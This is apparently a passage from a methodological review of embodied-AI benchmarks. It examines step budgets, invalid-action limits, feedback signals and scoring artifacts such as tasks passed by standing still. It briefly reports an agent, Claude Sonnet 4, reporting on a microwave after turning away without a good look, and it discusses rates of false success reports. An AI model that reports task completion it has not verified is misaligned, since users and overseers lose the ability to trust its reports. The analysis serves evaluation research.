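| Model | W | B | No report | Ended at invalid-action limit | No report minus limit | No report in repeated runs |
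|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12.7% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.0% | 6.6% | 90.8% | 58.1% | 32.7 | 34.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 18.3% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 19.9% | 79.0 | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.1% | 23.4% | 60.2% | 28.1% | 32.1 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (thinking) | 24.6% | 17.9% | 21.5% | 12.6% | 8.9 | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (thinking) | 21.0% | 17.7% | 28.8% | 18.0% | 10.8 | 11.8% |
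| Qwen3-VL-2B (thinking) | 15.2% | 3.6% | 71.0% | 69.3% | 1.7 | 1.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 13.5% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 67.2% | 29.4 | 30.9% |

The last column comes from a separate table, in which Chen and colleagues average two runs per model. It seems to contradict the first no-report column. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B failed to report in 98.9% of attempts in the first table but 0.1% in the second. The second figure most likely leaves out attempts that the invalid-action limit ended. Chen and colleagues don't say so in either table, but subtracting the limit column from the first no-report column gives the second to within 1.5 points for all eight models. Their written definition of "no report", in which the step budget expires first, also fits the second table better.

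If this inference is right, attempts in the main comparison that ended with neither a report nor an expired budget must have reached the invalid-action limit. These make up about 6% of attempts for InternVL3.5-38B, 7% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 12% for MiMo-Embodied-7B and 13% for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B. Interface failures are therefore still present in the main results, at rates that differ between models.

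The three excluded models failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 7.9 steps per attempt. If rejected actions count as steps, a model that never sent a valid action would exceed the invalid-action limits of the eight families after 4, 5, 7, 3, 9, 11, 11 and 13 steps, an average of 7.875. The parser therefore seems to have rejected almost everything Qwen3-VL-2B sent, from its first reply onwards.

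Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct averaged 20.6 steps, close to the mean budget of 21.5, and its episodes usually ended because it ran out of steps. Its actions were mostly valid, and in one version of the test it got close enough to the target in half of the approach tasks, but it hardly ever sent a report. Qwen3.5-2B falls between the two. Nearly all of its successes came from state verification, the task family in which a report can be the only action needed.

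### Completion without doing anything

Qwen3-VL-2B still has a W of 12.7%, which is odd for a model that sent almost no valid actions. The per-family results, from a run with a slightly shorter prompt and the same overall W, explain it:

| Family | W of Qwen3-VL-2B | Tasks out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| State verification | 95.2% | 119 |
| View search | 3.2% | 4 |
| Distance approach | 1.6% | 2 |
| Sequential manipulation | 1.6% | 2 |
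| The other four | 0.0% | 0 |

Of the 127 completed tasks, 119 are state verification tasks. In this family the object starts in view and already has the state that the model should report, so W requires only that the object is still visible at the end, and a model that never moves passes. The two completed sequential manipulation tasks may also have required no action, because several other very weak models score exactly 1.6% there, as they would if two of the goals were already met at the start.

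Acting can lower W in this family. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 73.6%, and in an example from Chen and colleagues, it turned away from a microwave that was in plain view and then reported on it without a good look. Claude Sonnet 4's overall W of 25.2% is about twice that of Qwen3-VL-2B, but over the seven families where the model has to act, the scores are 18.3% and 0.9%.

W was meant to separate what a model achieved in the world from how it reported the result. It does this in seven families, but in state verification it mostly measures whether the model left the camera alone. Overall W therefore has a floor of about 12 points in any comparison between a capable model and one that can't use the interface.

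### What the exclusion gains and what it hides

Chen and colleagues wanted to test whether models recognise that a task is done. A model that the harness stops after three malformed replies never has to make that judgment. If it stayed in the tables, its gap between W and B would look like a failure to report a completed task, when the cause was a formatting error such as a missing bracket. Excluding such models makes the remaining gaps easier to interpret, and putting their results in an appendix is much better than omitting them.

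The main tables therefore describe only models that could write VIGIL's JSON, which served as an unannounced first test. A reader who looks only at these tables would underestimate how much of a barrier the interface is, especially for small models, which are the most likely to fit on a robot's own computer.

The boundary between the groups is also unclear. InternVL3.5-2B is listed as a supplementary variant rather than an excluded model, although its B is zero and it hit the invalid-action limit more often than Qwen3.5-2B did. Qwen3.5-9B is outside the main comparison too, but its B of 23.4% is higher than that of ten of the 20 models in the comparison.

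Qwen3.5-9B is probably the most interesting case, because it clearly has some ability and the invalid-action limit ended 28.1% of its attempts. If those attempts had succeeded as often as the others, its B would have been 32.5% instead of 23.4%, which would rank sixth in the main table. This estimate is optimistic, because the attempts with many malformed replies were probably harder, but the interface may still account for several points of the difference.

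The results for Qwen3-VL-2B don't measure its household ability. The thinking version reached the invalid-action limit less often (69.3%) and gave the correct label in 41.6% of state-verification tasks in one run, where the standard version gave no correct labels. This shows that changing how the model generates its replies was enough for the parser to accept many of them. It doesn't prove that the model could perceive the states correctly, since random guessing between two labels would be right nearly half the time.

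### Two true-or-false signals

By default, a model in VIGIL has to judge from the next image whether an action worked. Chen and colleagues retested ten models with two extra signals after each action. One showed whether an object was too far away to touch, and the other showed whether something had blocked the path. Neither showed whether the task was complete.

| Model | W without signals | Change in W | B without signals | Change in B |
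|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | +13.9 | 56.4% | +13.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | +12.1 | 37.1% | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | +11.3 | 36.2% | +12.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | +8.0 | 37.8% | +12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | +4.5 | 24.7% | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (thinking) | 30.7% | +4.0 | 26.4% | +1.4 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5% | +3.0 | 21.3% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | +2.7 | 21.1% | +0.9 |
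| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | +2.6 | 18.9% | +3.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | −0.6 | 17.4% | +1.5 |

Feedback is a clear confound. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B differ by half a point on W without feedback signals and by about 13 points with them. The four models that gained most were already among the strongest, so the signals widened the gap between strong and weak models.

InternVL3.5-38B used the information to reduce its blocked moves from 11.94 to 7.38 per attempt, but it completed no more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 took 10.8 steps on average instead of 6.8, and its rate of false reports fell by 23 points. But few of the attempts it no longer abandoned became successes, and more of them ended without any report. Chen and colleagues infer that getting around the room and knowing when to report are separate problems, and the results for these two models support this.

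With feedback, Qwen3.6-27B's B rose by more than its W, and its rate of missing reports fell by 17.6 points. The model had been spending many steps on repeated clicks and blocked moves. Once it wasted fewer, it more often had steps left to finish and report. Part of the benefit of feedback may therefore come from saving steps, and a larger step budget without feedback might have produced some of the same gain.

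A second benchmark suggests that very little feedback is enough to improve performance. *UniETP* (2026), which combines four household simulators, tested Qwen3.6-27B with and without a signal that an action had succeeded. The signal raised the success rate from 48% to 66% in an easier mode, where the model gets a list of every object, and from 13% to 21% in a mode where it has to search. Adding a written reason for each failure changed neither average. *UniETP* concludes that current agents have trouble judging from images alone whether an action worked.

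The limits may contribute to that result in another way. *UniETP* stops an attempt after 50 steps or ten failed steps in these modes. A model that can't tell that an action failed may well repeat it until the tenth failure ends the attempt. In VIGIL, trying to move along a blocked path uses up steps but doesn't count toward the invalid-action limit.

*VisGym* (2026), a collection of environments for agents that use images, found that models without feedback were less likely to end an attempt themselves and performed worse overall. The Qwen models in VIGIL fit this pattern, since they reported more often with the signals, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 reported slightly less often with them.

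Whether to give feedback depends on what a tester wants to claim. Chen and colleagues modelled their signals on what a physical robot senses through its joints and motors, so the higher scores with feedback are probably more relevant for predicting performance on such a robot. The version without signals is a harder test of vision. Microsoft's *AsgardBench* offers three levels of feedback (none, minimal and detailed), so a tester can measure how much each model depends on it.

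### Other prompts, repeated runs and later tests

VIGIL's prompt warns the model twice against claiming success because things look right. These warnings could influence how models report, so Chen and colleagues removed them and reran 20 configurations of open models. Overall W changed by at most 3.5 points and B by at most 4.8. InternVL3.5-38B still ran out of budget in 68.2% of attempts, compared with 66.1% with the warnings.

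Scores for individual families changed much more than the totals. Without the warnings, Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 47.2% to 20.0% on B in state verification, while Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 51.2% to 71.2%. The overall profiles are fairly robust to this wording, but scores for a single family depend on it enough to make fine comparisons risky.

Chen and colleagues also ran the same 20 configurations twice under identical conditions. For 19 of them, both values of B lay within a point of their average. The exception was the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B, whose two runs were 5.4 points apart. This model also had the largest change in W when the warnings were removed, but that change may be only noise, because its two identical runs differed by just as much. The commercial models had only one run each.

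Later papers by overlapping teams reported quite different scores for the same models. *Capek 0.5* (2026), a report on a new model for robotics, retested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same benchmark as a baseline. W rose from 29.9% in the original study to 37.4%, and B rose from 20.6% to 28.8%. About half of the rise in B came from state verification. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because repeated runs in the original study rarely differed by more than two points. The settings for generating replies are a more plausible one. The new model beat this baseline by 1.2 points on W and 3.4 on B, less than the baseline's scores had changed between the two studies.

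*EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference still. It gave an agent written lessons from earlier tasks and measured W in two of VIGIL's families, with the default images and no feedback. Even without the lessons, the agent completed 25.6% of the search-and-interact tasks and 37.6% of the sequential ones with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with the 12.8% and 14.4% that Chen and colleagues had reported for the same model. The agent keeps a running summary of the task and works through subgoals, which may explain much of the increase.

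That increase averages 18 points over the two families, while the lessons the paper studies added another nine. Gu and colleagues give only W, so readers can't tell whether the agent also became better at reporting.

### The limits stayed fixed

Chen and colleagues varied the feedback, the prompt and, in the rescoring, the final report, but kept the step budgets and invalid-action limits fixed. Their results show how often the limits ended the weaker models' attempts, but not how many of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded.

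All of VIGIL's tests use one simulator and one set of controls, and the paper notes that other control interfaces, more realistic simulators and physical robots remain untested. It also describes the compulsory report as a measuring instrument in its own right, which may reveal failures that a plain stop command would hide.

The existing figures give some idea of what higher limits would change. Qwen3-VL-2B would almost certainly gain nothing, since all its replies were invalid. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct had enough steps to finish but rarely reported, so allowing more invalid actions wouldn't help it much either. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-2B produced both valid and invalid replies in the same test, so running them without the limit could show which tasks they couldn't do and which ones the limit kept them from finishing.

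## Experiments that varied the step budget

Three studies from 2026 varied the step budget to measure its effect, which EmbodiedBench and VIGIL did not do. They tested agents that edit 3D scenes, an agent in a simulated home and a robot arm. A fourth study, of agents that search stored conversations, helps to interpret their results.

### Editing 3D scenes with 10 to 150 steps

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven configurations of ten commercial models in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The task resembles robot control, though it involves no robot. The model looks at reference images, moves objects by writing code, renders a new image to check the result, and tries again. At the end, a program compares the scene with a hidden original and scores it from 0 to 100.

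The official step budget is 30 steps for arranging furniture and for finding a camera position, 35 for building furniture from scratch, 60 for reproducing how a cabinet or similar object opens and closes, and 80 for animating a scene. The overall score, which is the average across these five tasks, ranges from 38.6 for MiniMax M3 to 50.2 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

Zhao and colleagues then scored saved checkpoints as though every task had the same step budget, which they varied from 10 to 150. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points from the smallest budget to the largest, depending on the model, and the ranking of the models changed. Even the smallest gain is larger than the gap between first and last place on the leaderboard.

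Some of the reordering may be noise. The top three models are within 1.5 points of each other, each model attempted each case only once, and Doubao came first in just 64% of resamplings of the cases. But the largest gain exceeds the smallest by almost 16 points, which is hard to explain by near-ties.

The effect also varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Official budget | Official scores | Change from 10 to 150 steps |
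|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the camera position | 30 | 13.2 to 34.5 | +15.7 to +79.2 (average +51.3) |
| Building furniture | 35 | 7.1 to 12.3 | +2.7 to +8.8 |
| Opening and closing objects | 60 | 48.3 to 73.8 | −3.0 to +6.1 |

In the camera task, the model gets a furnished room and one picture of it, and must work out where the camera stood. It places a virtual camera, renders the view, compares the two pictures and adjusts, so every few steps can bring another correction. Since scores can't be negative, the average at 150 steps must be at least 51.3, about twice the leaderboard's 30-step average of 26.9. The official camera scores therefore depend heavily on how far each model gets in 30 steps. The task makes up a fifth of the overall score, so the difference between the largest and smallest camera gains amounts to 12.7 overall points, more than the gap between the top and bottom of the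 leaderboard.

A gain of 8.8 points in building furniture is large because all the scores on that task are low, with the best official score at 12.3.

For objects that open and close, the small change probably reflects the scoring more than the models' ability. If the model never moves a door, the error is the distance the door should have travelled, which is usually well under a metre, and the score falls to zero only when the error reaches a full metre. Doubao moved only 13 of 391 movable parts and still scored 59.6, the fourth-best result. Claude Opus 4.6 moved 255 parts and scored 63.7. An untouched object must therefore earn around 60 points, much as a model could "complete" VIGIL's state-verification tasks by standing still. With so many points awarded for doing nothing, extra steps can raise the score only a little, and they can lower it if the model moves the wrong part.

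Models also differed in how much of the official budgets they used. Claude Opus 4.6 used 82.9% on average, Doubao 34.3% and GPT-5.4 at medium effort 32.8%, though the three had almost the same overall scores. Across all eleven configurations, those that used more of their budgets tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.68). This is consistent with the rescoring, which compares each model with itself. A model that needs many steps may be less efficient, and a tight budget lowers its score more than that of a model that usually stops on its own after a third of the budget.

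The same step budget can also allow different amounts of work. Zhao and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, with unchanged step limits. Its overall score fell from 39.5 to 34.6, which would move it from tenth place to last. Its animation score fell from 49.9 to 27.0, partly because three of the ten scenes had no moving objects. Each reply in Claude Code counted as one step, so the limit capped the number of decision rounds. The two harnesses package image reading, edits and renders differently and use different system prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the lower scores.

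### Up to six spare steps in a simulated home

A fixed budget leaves more spare steps in short tasks than in long ones. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting the budget relative to each task. It represents each household task as a graph of situations, and in each situation the agent gets a first-person image and four written actions to choose from. A search program finds the shortest path to the goal, and the budget is the length of that path plus a few spare steps, three in the main results.

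One study tested whether agents learn from experience. Before each of 100 advanced tasks, the agent practised on two simpler ones. It then either kept the full record of its practice in its context or wrote itself a short summary. The budget test ran Qwen3.8-Flash in a harness called Hermes and varied the number of spare steps from zero to six.

| Condition | No spare steps | Three spare steps |
|---|---|---|
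| No practice | 0% | 8% |
| Practice, summary kept | 7% | 33% |
| Practice, full record kept | 15% | 44% |

Allowing more spare steps raised the success rate in all three conditions without changing their ranking. It also increased the measured benefit of practice. Keeping the full record raised the success rate by 15 points with no spare steps and by 36 points with three.

The 0% needs explaining, because the tasks are not especially hard to understand. An advanced task has four goals, and each takes exactly three steps: look at the object, walk to it, and operate it. In one simpler task, the model has to turn off a ceiling light. The correct first choice is a remark that the light is still on. The simulator rejects "Head over to the ceiling light area", which seems a sensible start, because the model hasn't looked at the light yet. Huang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to reword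 the options so that they would not reveal the three-step pattern.

With no spare steps, one refused action makes the model fail the task. A model that has never practised cannot know the order the simulator requires, so the strictest budget mostly tests whether it can guess this rule. Other results from the study fit this reading. Practice reduced the share of invalid choices by 13 to 20 percentage points. A single practice task brought most of the improvement, and up to six brought no consistent further gain, as one would expect if models mainly learned one rule. Some of what the benchmark counts as transferring household skills is therefore probably following the interface's rules.

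The agent gained less from spare steps than it would have if its errors were independent and used up one step each. With no spare steps, it had to make twelve correct choices in a row, so its 15% success rate corresponds to being right about 85% of the time at each choice. Under those assumptions, three spare steps would raise the success rate to 83%, but the agent reached only 44%. Some wrong choices use up more than one step, because the model turns to another object and has to turn back. It may also repeat a mistake, and some tasks are surely harder than others. Estimates of the benefit of a larger budget are likely to be too high if they assume independent errors.

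### Cutting a finished run and limiting a live one

Zhao and colleagues calculated a model's 10-step score from what it had done by step 10 of a longer run, rather than running it again with a limit of 10. Whether the two methods give the same score depends on what the model knows about the limit.

Suppose the harness checks the goal after every step and ends the attempt as soon as the goal holds. Let T be the number of steps the agent needs, with T infinite if it would never succeed. If nothing in the model's context depends on the budget H, the success rate is

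S(H) = P(T ≤ H)

If an agent isn't told its step limit and each run stops when it reaches the goal, the first 30 steps of a run with a limit of 150 are statistically the same as a run with a limit of 30. One set of long runs then gives the success rate at every smaller budget. *SceneActBench* nearly meets these conditions for the camera, furniture and opening tasks. Their prompts mention no step limit, but the benchmark scores the state of the scene at the cut-off and does not stop at a goal. Huang, Chen and colleagues don't say whether they reran their agent for each budget. If they took all the results from the longest runs, the success rates could not have fallen as the budget grew.

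The formula no longer holds once the limit affects the agent's behaviour. A model that knows it has two steps left may stop exploring and finish, and a harness may require a final answer at the limit. In a test with a mandatory final report, such as VIGIL, truncating completed runs gives B = 0 to any attempt that had not reported by the cutoff, even if a warning would have prompted a correct report.

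Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, provide figures on the size of this effect. Their agents answer questions by looking things up in a store of past conversations, so this is not an embodied test, but the limits work in the same way. The original runs had a low limit on the number of turns. Shao and colleagues took every run with exactly two look-ups and repeated it with a limit of six turns, leaving the agent to decide when to stop. For Qwen3-8B, that meant replacing 4,485 of 10,000 runs, with this effect on the full set:

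| Outcome for Qwen3-8B | Low limit | Limit of six turns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, at most two look-ups | 61.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct, more than two | 0% | 10.4% |
| Wrong, at most two look-ups | 38.5% | 9.6% |
| Wrong, more than two | 0% | 27.2% |

Under the higher limit, the share of correct answers rose only from 61.5% to 63.2%, but the failures changed much more. All of them were quick wrong answers under the low limit, while most were long searches ending in a wrong answer under the higher one. A tester who used only one limit could therefore conclude that the model gives up too early or that it searches too much, depending on the limit.

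Correct answers within two look-ups also fell, from 61.5% when the harness stopped the model at two to 52.8% when the limit was higher. The model could often answer after two look-ups when made to stop, but it kept searching when allowed more. For Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, the two figures were nearly identical (80.9% and 81.0%). Running a model with a high limit and then counting only the answers it gave within a lower one can therefore also be a confound, since it penalises models that use extra look-ups when they have them.

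Shao and colleagues nevertheless apply their main look-up budgets after the runs, because a different prompt for each budget would change the agent's behaviour as well as the scoring rule. This is sensible for counting how many recorded runs met a requirement, but to find out how a robot performs under a limit it knows about, a tester has to run it under that limit.

### A slight fall at 100 steps

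The formula also helps judge a result in which a larger budget seems to hurt performance. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm put six to ten coloured objects into a cupboard with compartments of different sizes. Their agent proposes several commands at a time, scores them and carries out the best. It then evaluates the outcome and updates its weights during the attempt.

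The agent scored 51.5% with a budget of 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. These figures appear to be the share of objects that ended up in any compartment, not the share of attempts in which everything fitted, because the study's main result on the first measure is 60.2%.

Picking up and placing an object are separate commands, so ten objects need at least 20 steps. A 30-step budget therefore leaves only ten steps for mistakes, which probably helps explain why performance rose when the budget increased to 50. Hong and colleagues report that agents often ran out of steps before they had placed everything.

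They suggest that the fall at 100 steps occurs because an agent with a generous budget explores more and commits less, and because errors have more time to build up. They conclude that a moderate budget encourages focused behaviour.

The first explanation doesn't fit the paper's description of the agent. The agent's prompt contains the task, the current observation, the previous action and the previous assessment, but no step count or limit. Without that information, the agent can't adjust its exploration to suit the limit, so its first 50 steps should be the same whether the limit is 50 or 100, apart from chance.

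Any real harm must then come after step 50, in attempts that were still unfinished. The agent might take an object out to make room and fail to put it back. The weight updates also continue, and they can make the agent perform worse. With a larger set of adjustable weights, the same training made the agent produce identical outputs whatever it saw, and its score fell to 34.8%. Repeated updates over 100 steps could conceivably cause a milder version of this. That would be a side effect of this method, so it would not be a reason to give other agents fewer steps.

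The 0.6-point fall may also be due to chance. The study gives no error bars for it, and reports the result for the default setting as 60.0% in one place and 60.2% in another. Even if every object were an independent trial, distinguishing 60.0% from 59.4% with reasonable confidence would take more than 50,000 objects per budget, or several thousand attempts.

Hong and colleagues also tripled the step budget of a simpler agent, without the scoring and weight updates, on a set of household tasks. Its average success rate fell from 8.8% to 8.5%. The percentages imply that it completed one fewer task in one category and one more in another. The researchers report that the agent kept returning to the same places and repeating failed placements, so its problem was not a shortage of steps.

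### The argument over tight budgets

The first argument for a tight budget is efficiency. A robot that needs 100 moves to fetch a cup is slower and costs more to run than one that needs 12, and many people would call it less capable. *ALFRED* set its limits with efficiency in mind. Shao and colleagues argue similarly that a software agent's correct answer may be of little use if it takes five look-ups and the user can allow only two.

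A large step budget can also let an agent succeed by guessing. *EmbodiedCLBench* offers four options at each step and needs twelve correct choices. Suppose an agent picks at random and a wrong choice only uses up one step. With the standard budget of 15 steps, it would succeed about once in 80,000 attempts. With 100 steps, it would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. In practice, wrong choices could lead to detours that slow the agent down, but a large enough budget would still make the score meaningless, which is a good reason for the benchmark's small budget.

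A single cut-off measures efficiency badly. With a budget of 30 steps, an agent that finishes in 12 gets the same credit as one that finishes in 30, while one that needs 31 gets none. Testers who care about efficiency can report how many steps each successful attempt took, alongside the success rate.

The choice of cut-off can also decide which system wins. Shao and colleagues compared two memory systems, HippoRAG and LiCoMemory, using the same model and the same recorded runs:

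| Look-ups allowed | HippoRAG | LiCoMemory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 63.1% |

HippoRAG makes a single look-up, so a larger allowance can't help it. Neither system is better in general, and the better choice for someone limited to two look-ups is different from the better choice for someone who can make five. A table with only one of these rows wouldn't show this difference.

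It is therefore better to report results at several budgets, which also shows how scores change as the budget grows. With a third memory system, MemOS-Tree, raising the allowance from two look-ups to six added 11.2 points for Qwen3-235B, 0.2 for Qwen3-8B and nothing for Qwen3-32B. If scores rise steeply, the agent was still making progress when the limit stopped it. If they stay flat, the agent may have already finished, got stuck, given up with steps to spare, or hit a token or round limit first. Testers can tell these cases apart by recording why each attempt ended.

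A curve of success against step budget can also account for blind search if it includes a random agent. Once the budget is large enough for random choices to begin to succeed, a high score no longer shows much skill. In *EmbodiedCLBench* this happens well above 15 steps, so researchers could test larger budgets and still measure skill.

The number of runs needed depends on the type of test. If the agent doesn't know the limit and the harness checks the goal at every step, testers need to run each task only once, with the largest budget, and record the step at which the agent succeeds. If the agent knows the limit or has to submit a final report, each budget needs its own runs. Three or four budgets would usually be enough. The remaining effort would be better used to repeat runs, because a difference as small as the one between the 50-step and 100-step results in the cupboard test can't be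 interpreted without repeats.

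## NativeEmbodied and EmbodiedLab: benchmarks built on native control

Peng and colleagues built NativeEmbodied, released in February 2026, because they thought earlier benchmarks did too much of the agent's work, for example by teleporting it to a desk. They also object to movement in fixed amounts, as in EB-Navigation, and to measuring only success on a whole task, which mixes several skills, so a failure doesn't show which skill was missing.

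### Movement in metres and degrees

NativeEmbodied runs in AI2-THOR, as VIGIL does. Its eight commands move the agent in four directions, turn it left or right, and tilt its view up or down. The model chooses each distance or angle and gives one action per reply. The benchmark has 1,085 tasks of seven kinds. Three of the kinds are whole tasks, and the other four each isolate one skill.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Step budget | Best score | Lowest score of 11 commercial models |
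|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | answer a question about the room, such as how many ladles it contains | 30 | 52.4% | 31.1% |
| Search | find an object, approach it and centre the view on it | 30 | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| Interaction | put a named object in or on a named piece of furniture | 30 | 38.3% | 19.7% |
| Perception | list the visible objects, where they are and what they rest on | – | 84.0 | 73.4 |
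| Spatial alignment | centre the view on a nearby visible object by turning and tilting only | 15 | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Navigation | get within a metre of a visible object from the far corner of the room | 15 | 63.2% | 27.8% |
| Planning | complete a task with ready-made navigation commands | 20 | 72.5% | 48.2% |

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had the best score on every task. The perception figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of listed items that were correct with the share of correct items that the model listed.

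Two of the tasks relax the native-control rule. The Interaction task adds commands for picking up, putting in, opening and closing, so the simulator handles the grasping. The Planning task supplies navigation commands so that poor navigation doesn't distort the measure of planning ability.

Peng and colleagues state no rule for invalid output, so it is unclear how an unreadable reply affects an attempt. Collisions evidently don't end an attempt, because the researchers describe agents that get stuck in corners and waste much of their budget repeatedly bumping into things.

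### From skill scores to whole tasks

The Search task combines walking up to an object with centring the view on it, and the benchmark also tests those two skills separately. Each skill test allows 15 steps and Search allows 30. If the skills were independent and Search needed nothing else, its success rate would be the product of the success rates on the two skill tests.

| Model | Alignment | Navigation | Product | Actual Search score |
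|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.2% | 63.2% | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.1% | 41.7% | 18.8% | 14.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 35.4% | 16.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.2% | 42.4% | 8.6% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 50.0% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 39.3% | 53.5% | 21.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.4% | 27.8% | 10.1% | 0.0% |

For 13 of the 15 models, the product is within six points of the actual score, although for the weakest models both figures are close to zero. GPT-4o could cross the room half the time but could rarely aim its view, which is enough to explain its failure at Search.

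The two Claude 4 models did much worse than expected from their skills, so something else must have gone wrong. They may have stopped looking too early, since Peng and colleagues list premature conclusions among the common errors. The published step counts don't show whether they did, because the measure that includes failed attempts counts each one as 31 steps in a 30-step task, whatever its real length.

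Peng and colleagues also tested their explanation by replacing one skill at a time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it a written list of the objects in view, a command that centres the view on a visible object, a command that teleports it to a visible object, or a list of subtasks. The written list of objects made little difference. Teleporting and the list of subtasks both helped in Exploration and Interaction, while the centring command helped most in Search. This model had scored only 9.8% on alignment, so it had a lot to gain from the centring command, and o3 might show a different pattern.

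The replacement commands also save steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 7.8 steps on average when it succeeded at Navigation, while a teleport takes one, so some of the gain may come from having more steps left. Peng and colleagues exclude this kind of command from the benchmark, so the experiment is also a small measurement of how much native control lowers the score.

The Planning and Interaction tests offer another such comparison. Both involve handling objects, and the percentages imply 193 tasks in each, though the tasks may not be identical. With ready-made navigation, o4-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 66.3% to 52.3%, but under native control it lost by 26.4% to 32.6%, so the better choice between the two models depends on whether navigation is provided.

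The effect of reasoning depends on the level of control. When Peng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus think before each action, the models improved at perception and planning but got worse at alignment and navigation.

### A robot laboratory with three levels of help

*EmbodiedLab*, released in October 2026, requires agents to use lower-level commands than "move ahead 0.5 metres". The agents control a robot arm in a simulated laboratory and carry out science experiments without a procedure to follow. In 30 of the 35 tasks, the agent has to determine a hidden quantity that differs in every instance, such as the stiffness of a spring. In the other five, it has to achieve the best result the apparatus allows, such as building the strongest bridge within a weight limit.

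The agent writes and runs code, reads the instruments through three cameras and submits one answer. A measurement succeeds only if the answer is within the tolerance (0.2% to 5% for most quantities), the instrument records support it, and the agent has put everything back.

The designers tested agents at three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below:

- T0 is native control. The agent sets target angles for the arm's seven joints and opens or closes the gripper. It also has a solver that converts a hand position into joint angles, but the solver doesn't check for collisions or plan a path.
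- T1 adds true depth, a tool that outlines an object the agent points at, and a planner that moves the hand without collisions because it knows where the obstacles really are.
- T2 adds a library of skills for locating, grasping, carrying, placing, pressing, pushing and sliding. The designers extracted these from successful runs by the strongest agents.

At T0, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of all 35 tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%. The other four agents were below 9%. For the 30 measurement tasks, the success rates by level were:

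| Agent | T0 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.3% | 53.3% | not run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.0% | 46.7% | not run |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.3% | 30.0% | not run |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.0% | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.3% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

True depth and collision-free planning raised success rates by 0 to 10.0 percentage points, with an average of 5. A gain of 10 points is three tasks out of 30, and judging by the percentages, each task was probably run only once or twice, so no single agent's gain is reliable. A small benefit is still likely, because six of the seven agents improved and none got worse. But better depth and a motion planner alone would not let these agents succeed on most tasks.

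The skill library made a bigger difference. From T1 to T2, the four weaker agents gained between 10.0 and 26.7 points, and DeepSeek reached the score that GPT-6 Astra had under native control. On the five optimisation tasks, the library raised DeepSeek and Kimi from 0% to 10% and left the other two at 0%.

### Checking the budget and the tolerance

EmbodiedLab limits simulated time rather than steps, allowing 200 to 1,500 seconds for a measurement task, and also limits real time. Few failures on the measurement tasks at T0 came from running out of time. Only 8.6% of failed runs with a recorded end had used up the budget, even counting runs in which the agent stopped after using 95% of the simulated time. None of these were runs by Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek or Kimi. In the other failed runs, the agent submitted an answer or stopped with budget left.

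The agents also gave up early on the optimisation tasks. In 51% of the unsuccessful runs that agents ended themselves, they left more than a third of the budget unused. In four fifths of all runs on these tasks, the agent measured at most one design, although finding a good one requires comparing several.

Strict marking explains even less of the low success rate. Rescoring the measurement runs with every tolerance multiplied by ten raised the mean success rate only from 19.3% to 20.7%. No agent gained more than 5.0 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. Of the runs with a numerical answer, 61.6% were already within the original tolerance, but many of those still failed because the evidence was inadequate or the agent had left the bench in disorder.

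These checks make it hard to attribute failures to the budget without further evidence, but they don't show how a larger budget would affect the results, because the designers kept the budget fixed.

But the budget mattered a good deal in *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026), where coding agents controlled simulated robots through ROS 2, the standard software for reading a robot's sensors and driving its motors. In 140 of the 413 failed attempts analysed, Claude Opus 5 ran out of budget while coping with undocumented behaviour, such as a mobile base that shifted when the arm pushed against something. On one set of longer tasks, raising the limit from 100 to 200 decision rounds increased its success rate from 50% to 70%. The 8.6% figure is therefore specific to EmbodiedLab's tasks and budgets.

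### The first decisive error

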